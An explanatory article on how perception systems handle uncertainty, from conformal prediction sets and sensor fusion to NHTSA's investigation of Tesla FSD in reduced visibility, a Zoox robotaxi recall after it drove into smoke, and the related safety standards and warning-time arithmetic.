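A system that can't decide between a jug and a mug could say "jug or mug". Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, is a method of choosing such sets so that they contain the right name at a chosen rate. The simplest version needs a trained classifier and some labelled pictures that played no part in training:

1. For each of the *n* labelled pictures, compute 1 minus the softmax share of the correct name. A high value means that the classifier did badly.
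2. Choose an acceptable miss rate *α*. Sort the values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call it *q*.
3. For a new picture, list every name whose share is at least 1 − *q*.

Suppose nine pictures have values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, and the acceptable miss rate is 0.2. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *q* is the eighth value, 0.60, and the set includes every name with a share of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

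The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new picture is like the nine others, its value is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten values. In eight of those places it is no higher than *q*, so the set contains the right name with a probability of 0.8. This holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated or inaccurate, but an inaccurate classifier produces larger sets.

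"Like the others" means the pictures are exchangeable, so shuffling the new one in with the old ones would make no statistical difference. Occlusion breaks this assumption if the labelled pictures show whole objects and the new one doesn't. The system that records a hidden spout as missing gives the covered jug shares of 0.212 for jug, 0.576 for mug and 0.212 for bowl. With the threshold of 0.40, its set is "mug" alone, which is wrong but looks as certain as any correct set. If the system skips the hidden spout, the shares are 0.422 for jug, 0.422 for mug and 0.155 for bowl, and the set is "jug or mug".

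Adding partly hidden objects to the labelled pictures, in the proportion the camera will record, restores the guarantee only on average. If one picture in ten shows a partly hidden object, the sets could contain the right name for 94% of whole objects and 54% of partly hidden ones and still reach 90% overall. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each level of covering, but the system then has to estimate how much of each object is hidden. OASIC's severity estimate could provide this, although its maps became unreliable under the heaviest covering.

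Another correction gives more weight to labelled pictures that resemble those the system receives in use. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 that this restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are correct. Each weight is how common a kind of picture is in use divided by how common it is in the labelled set, a ratio that is hard to estimate for images. If the labelled set contains no picture of a car with its whole front hidden, no weighting can make up for the missing examples.

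Video causes a further problem because successive frames aren't exchangeable. Mud on the lens stays there from one frame to the next, so a system that misses 10% of objects over a year may miss nearly all of them for ten minutes.

### Broader names, other views and other sensors

When a specific answer would be a guess, a system can often give a useful answer by naming a broader category. Jug and mug, at 0.422 each, are below Chow's threshold of 0.8, but together they reach 0.844, so the system can answer "a vessel with a handle". This is useful if the next step is the same for everything in the category. A car that detects "something solid in the lane" can brake without knowing whether it is a sofa or a motorcycle, but the broader answer doesn't help a machine that has to sort jugs and mugs into separate bins.

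Another view can recover information that the current picture lacks. Suppose a robot can't tell whether an object is a jug or a mug because a box may be hiding a spout. Guessing has an expected loss of 0.5, and abstaining has a loss of 0.2. Suppose also that moving the camera adds a loss of 0.05 and reveals the answer 80% of the time. If the robot abstains otherwise, its expected loss is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09, which is lower than if it guesses or abstains without looking again.

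Moving the camera helps when a box blocks the object, but not when mud covers the lens, because the mud moves with the camera. Cleaning the lens is the better response in that case. Ten frames taken through the same mud are much weaker evidence than ten independent pictures, and a system that treats them as independent will become more confident without gaining much information.

A different kind of sensor may work where a camera fails. Radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through fog and dust that scatter visible light. Lidar measures distance with laser light, so glare affects it less than it affects a camera, but thick fog and smoke scatter its beam too. If a camera and a radar each miss 10% of stopped cars, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same car only 1% of the time. If the same cause makes both sensors fail, they can miss the same car up to 10% of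 the time.

Adding sensors also adds false alarms. Automotive radar picks up echoes from bridges, signs and metal covers in the road, and often can't tell them from a stopped car. A system that brakes whenever any of its sensors reports an obstacle will brake for every sensor's false alarms. A real system can therefore do worse with an extra sensor if it combines the signals badly, although an ideal observer never would, since it could ignore the extra signal.

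Handing the decision to a person helps if the person sees more than the system does, is paying attention and has time to act. Document readers can meet these conditions easily, for instance by marking a digit as illegible for an auditor to check. The conditions are harder to meet in a car, because the same fog may block the driver's view, the driver's attention drifts when the car does most of the driving, and there are only seconds to act.

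### Tesla's degraded cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. It relies entirely on cameras to detect what is ahead. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether FSD fails to notice when those cameras can't see properly, or warns the driver too late. NHTSA opened the current stage of the case, an engineering analysis titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (EA26002), on March 18, 2026. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The summary lists two crashes with injuries but only one injury, so the number of people hurt is unclear.

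NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes, and it covered about 2.4 million vehicles. Tesla had started moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and as part of that change it introduced software to detect degraded vision. This software is a detector of the kind discussed earlier, with the driver as its fallback. According to NHTSA, in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

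Tesla began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

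These are allegations under investigation, and a crash rate can't be calculated from nine crashes alone. The agency has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each driving mode, but a fair comparison would need the miles driven in fog, glare and dust, with and without FSD. The repeated pattern of late or missing alerts is stronger evidence, and it points to a fault in the detector whatever the overall crash rate.

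### How early a warning has to come

A car travelling at *v* metres per second needs *vr* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, where *r* is the driver's reaction time in seconds and *a* is the braking deceleration in metres per second squared. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², that is 45 + 75 = 120 metres. At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in four seconds, so the driver needs a warning at least four seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. The next table shows what happens if the warning comes later.

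| Warning before the car would reach the obstacle | Distance to the obstacle | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 120 m | 75 m | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 45 m | 19 m/s (68 km/h) |
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 15 m | 27 m/s (97 km/h) |
| 1 second | 30 m | None | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |

A warning two seconds ahead is thus nearly useless for braking, although the driver might still steer away. The four-second figure assumes an alert driver and a dry road. A driver who needs three seconds to look up and understand the situation needs the warning 5.5 seconds ahead. If a slippery road halves the deceleration to 3 m/s², an alert driver needs it 6.5 seconds ahead. But an alert driver on a dry road needs a gap of only about 23 metres if the car in front is moving at a steady 20 m/s.

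The detector's own delays come on top of this. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2, the agency asked Tesla for each of them separately:

- the time from when something that obscures the view first appears to when the system recognizes the problem
- the time from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- the time from initial detection to an alert
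- the time from the alert to disengagement, when the driver has to take over.

The agency also asked how long before each crash the last alert came, and which conditions the system cannot recognize at all.

If recognition takes one second and the alert follows half a second later, the dust or glare has to come into view while the car is still 5.5 seconds, or 165 metres, from the obstacle. If the system disengages as it gives the alert, nobody controls the car during the 1.5 seconds the driver takes to react.

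In thick fog, an alert that waits for an obstacle comes too late. If the fog hides everything more than 60 metres away, a stopped car appears two seconds ahead, but the driver needs four seconds' warning. The system therefore has to warn about poor visibility before it detects an obstacle. It can also slow the car. With the same reaction time and braking, the driver can stop within 60 metres at speeds up to about 19 m/s (69 km/h). An automated system that reacts in half a second could do so at up to 24 m/s (86 km/h), if it recognizes the obstacle as soon as it appears.

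Warning earlier means more false alarms. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 stretches of road, of which ten have dangerously poor visibility. If it catches nine of the ten and also raises an alarm on 2% of the others, there are about 209 alarms and only 4% of them are justified. Drivers learn to ignore such a warning. In its letter, NHTSA asked for the thresholds of Tesla's detector, its counts of correct and false alarms, and any loss of detection that resulted from efforts to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Tesla may have wanted to annoy drivers less, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message, and can't start reacting until they notice it.

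### Tesla's position

Tesla's instructions make the driver responsible for noticing dangerous conditions. The owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance, and tells drivers to be ready to take over at all times. On this view, an attentive driver can see the fog and doesn't need the car to point it out.

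This argument is somewhat convincing for fog but less so for glare. Drivers can't see the camera's picture, which low sun may wash out even when sunglasses and a visor let them see the road. NHTSA points out that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to intervene. The agency also excludes problems the car can overcome by itself, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights.

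Tesla's public statements also undercut the manual. The agency listed 15 of them and asked whether each implied more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another was a reply by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to a post with a video that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when visibility drops.

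Tesla also claimed in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a second document with the same title that closed the first stage of the case. The feature's name suggests that the software works from the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. That could preserve detail that processing loses, but it can't recover light that dust or fog has blocked. The agency has asked for Tesla's test results and for an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

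Musk said he removed radar because it made the combined signal worse. In a public post that appears in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. According to *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), from the news site Electrek, he accepted in private messages published by the site that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek's writer disputes this and says that such radar is now common.

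Both sides can be partly right. A coarse radar that often reports bridges as obstacles may make a car brake needlessly on clear days, when the cameras work well. But the nine crashes happened when the cameras were working badly, and radar may be the best sensor available in dust even if it adds mostly noise in sunshine. A system could give radar more weight as the cameras degrade, but only if it can detect that they are degraded, and that ability is in question.

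The agency also wants to know the background to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's decision, infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is weak evidence for that inference.

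Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes and the tradeoff with false alarms. The request about the time intervals kept its August deadline. As of early December, there were no reports of a recall or of the case closing. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) explains that an engineering analysis comes before the agency can press for a recall. The agency can also close the case without a recall.

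### A driverless car in smoke

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its software has to handle poor visibility by itself. On June 20, 2026, an empty car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where emergency crews were working. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car drove into the scene, which had no cones around it, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed out, and the crews then put cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt.

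Quartz (2026) reports that the event happened in Las Vegas. Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, pointed to a garage fire in San Francisco on the same day, but had no evidence that a Zoox car was there. The article also includes Zoox's correction that this kind of remote guidance is not remote control, so the car was still driving itself.

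Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its cars. The stated defect is that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. As a stopgap, Zoox strengthened its existing measures to keep cars away from active fires, and on July 15 it released new software to the whole fleet. Zoox says it found no other event of this kind. This is only mildly reassuring because the affected software had been on the road only since April 23 and such a small fleet rarely encounters a burning building.

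Zoox's recall report leaves the cause blank. In the report, Zoox describes the update as improving an existing ability to detect heavy smoke, but in a statement quoted in Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, the company describes it as adding that ability to a system that could already detect emergency scenes. If the statement is accurate, the car had no category for heavy smoke and so no basis for treating it as a hazard.

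Zoox's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the event suggests that extra sensors are not a complete answer. Radar may well have shown that the road beyond the smoke was passable, or shown nothing useful about hoses and firefighters. Either way, the car needed a rule to stop before entering smoke thick enough to hide the road.

Stopping is safe only where the stationary car won't obstruct or endanger others. The Zoox car stopped inside the emergency scene, where a stationary car can block a fire engine. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall became public, the top US car-safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that the agency told developers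 to present solutions by the end of July. Stopping in a motorway lane in fog is also risky, because the next driver may not see the car in time.

### What the safety standards require

The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts driving systems into levels by which tasks the driver and the system each perform. At level 2, which includes FSD, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver monitors the road and has to take over when necessary. At level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over on request. At level 4, which includes Zoox's cars, the system has to bring the car to a safe state without help. J3016 only defines terms and doesn't specify how well a system must see.

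ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with sensors that work as designed but can't cope with the conditions, such as a working camera facing the sun. Ordinary functional-safety standards cover broken parts. Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that could make a system dangerous, such as glare, reduce the risk, and test for conditions they hadn't thought of. The standard sets no minimum visibility or warning time, and companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it.

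The United States has no federal standard for how a system like FSD must perform in fog or glare. The agency relies on its power to order recalls of vehicles with safety defects, so the Tesla case depends on what counts as an adequate warning. A narrower US rule from 2024, on automatic emergency braking in new cars, requires the braking system to monitor itself continuously for malfunctions, including those caused only by an obstructed sensor, and to show the driver a warning. The rule's original deadline for most manufacturers is September 2029.

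United Nations regulations, which apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries but not in the United States, go further. Regulation 171, which covers systems that need a supervising driver, requires these systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged. It also prohibits manufacturers from misleading customers about what the systems can do, which is the issue behind the 15 statements in the Tesla letter.

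Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Such a system must detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, refusing to switch on or returning control to the driver. After asking the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, and it should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s².

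A car travelling at a constant 30 m/s covers 300 metres in ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 112.5 metres. If the driver doesn't respond, the system may therefore have to drive safely for more than 400 metres after deciding that it can't see well enough. It can do this only if it asks for help while its sensors still work reasonably well, slows down while it waits, or has another sensor that the fog or glare hasn't affected.
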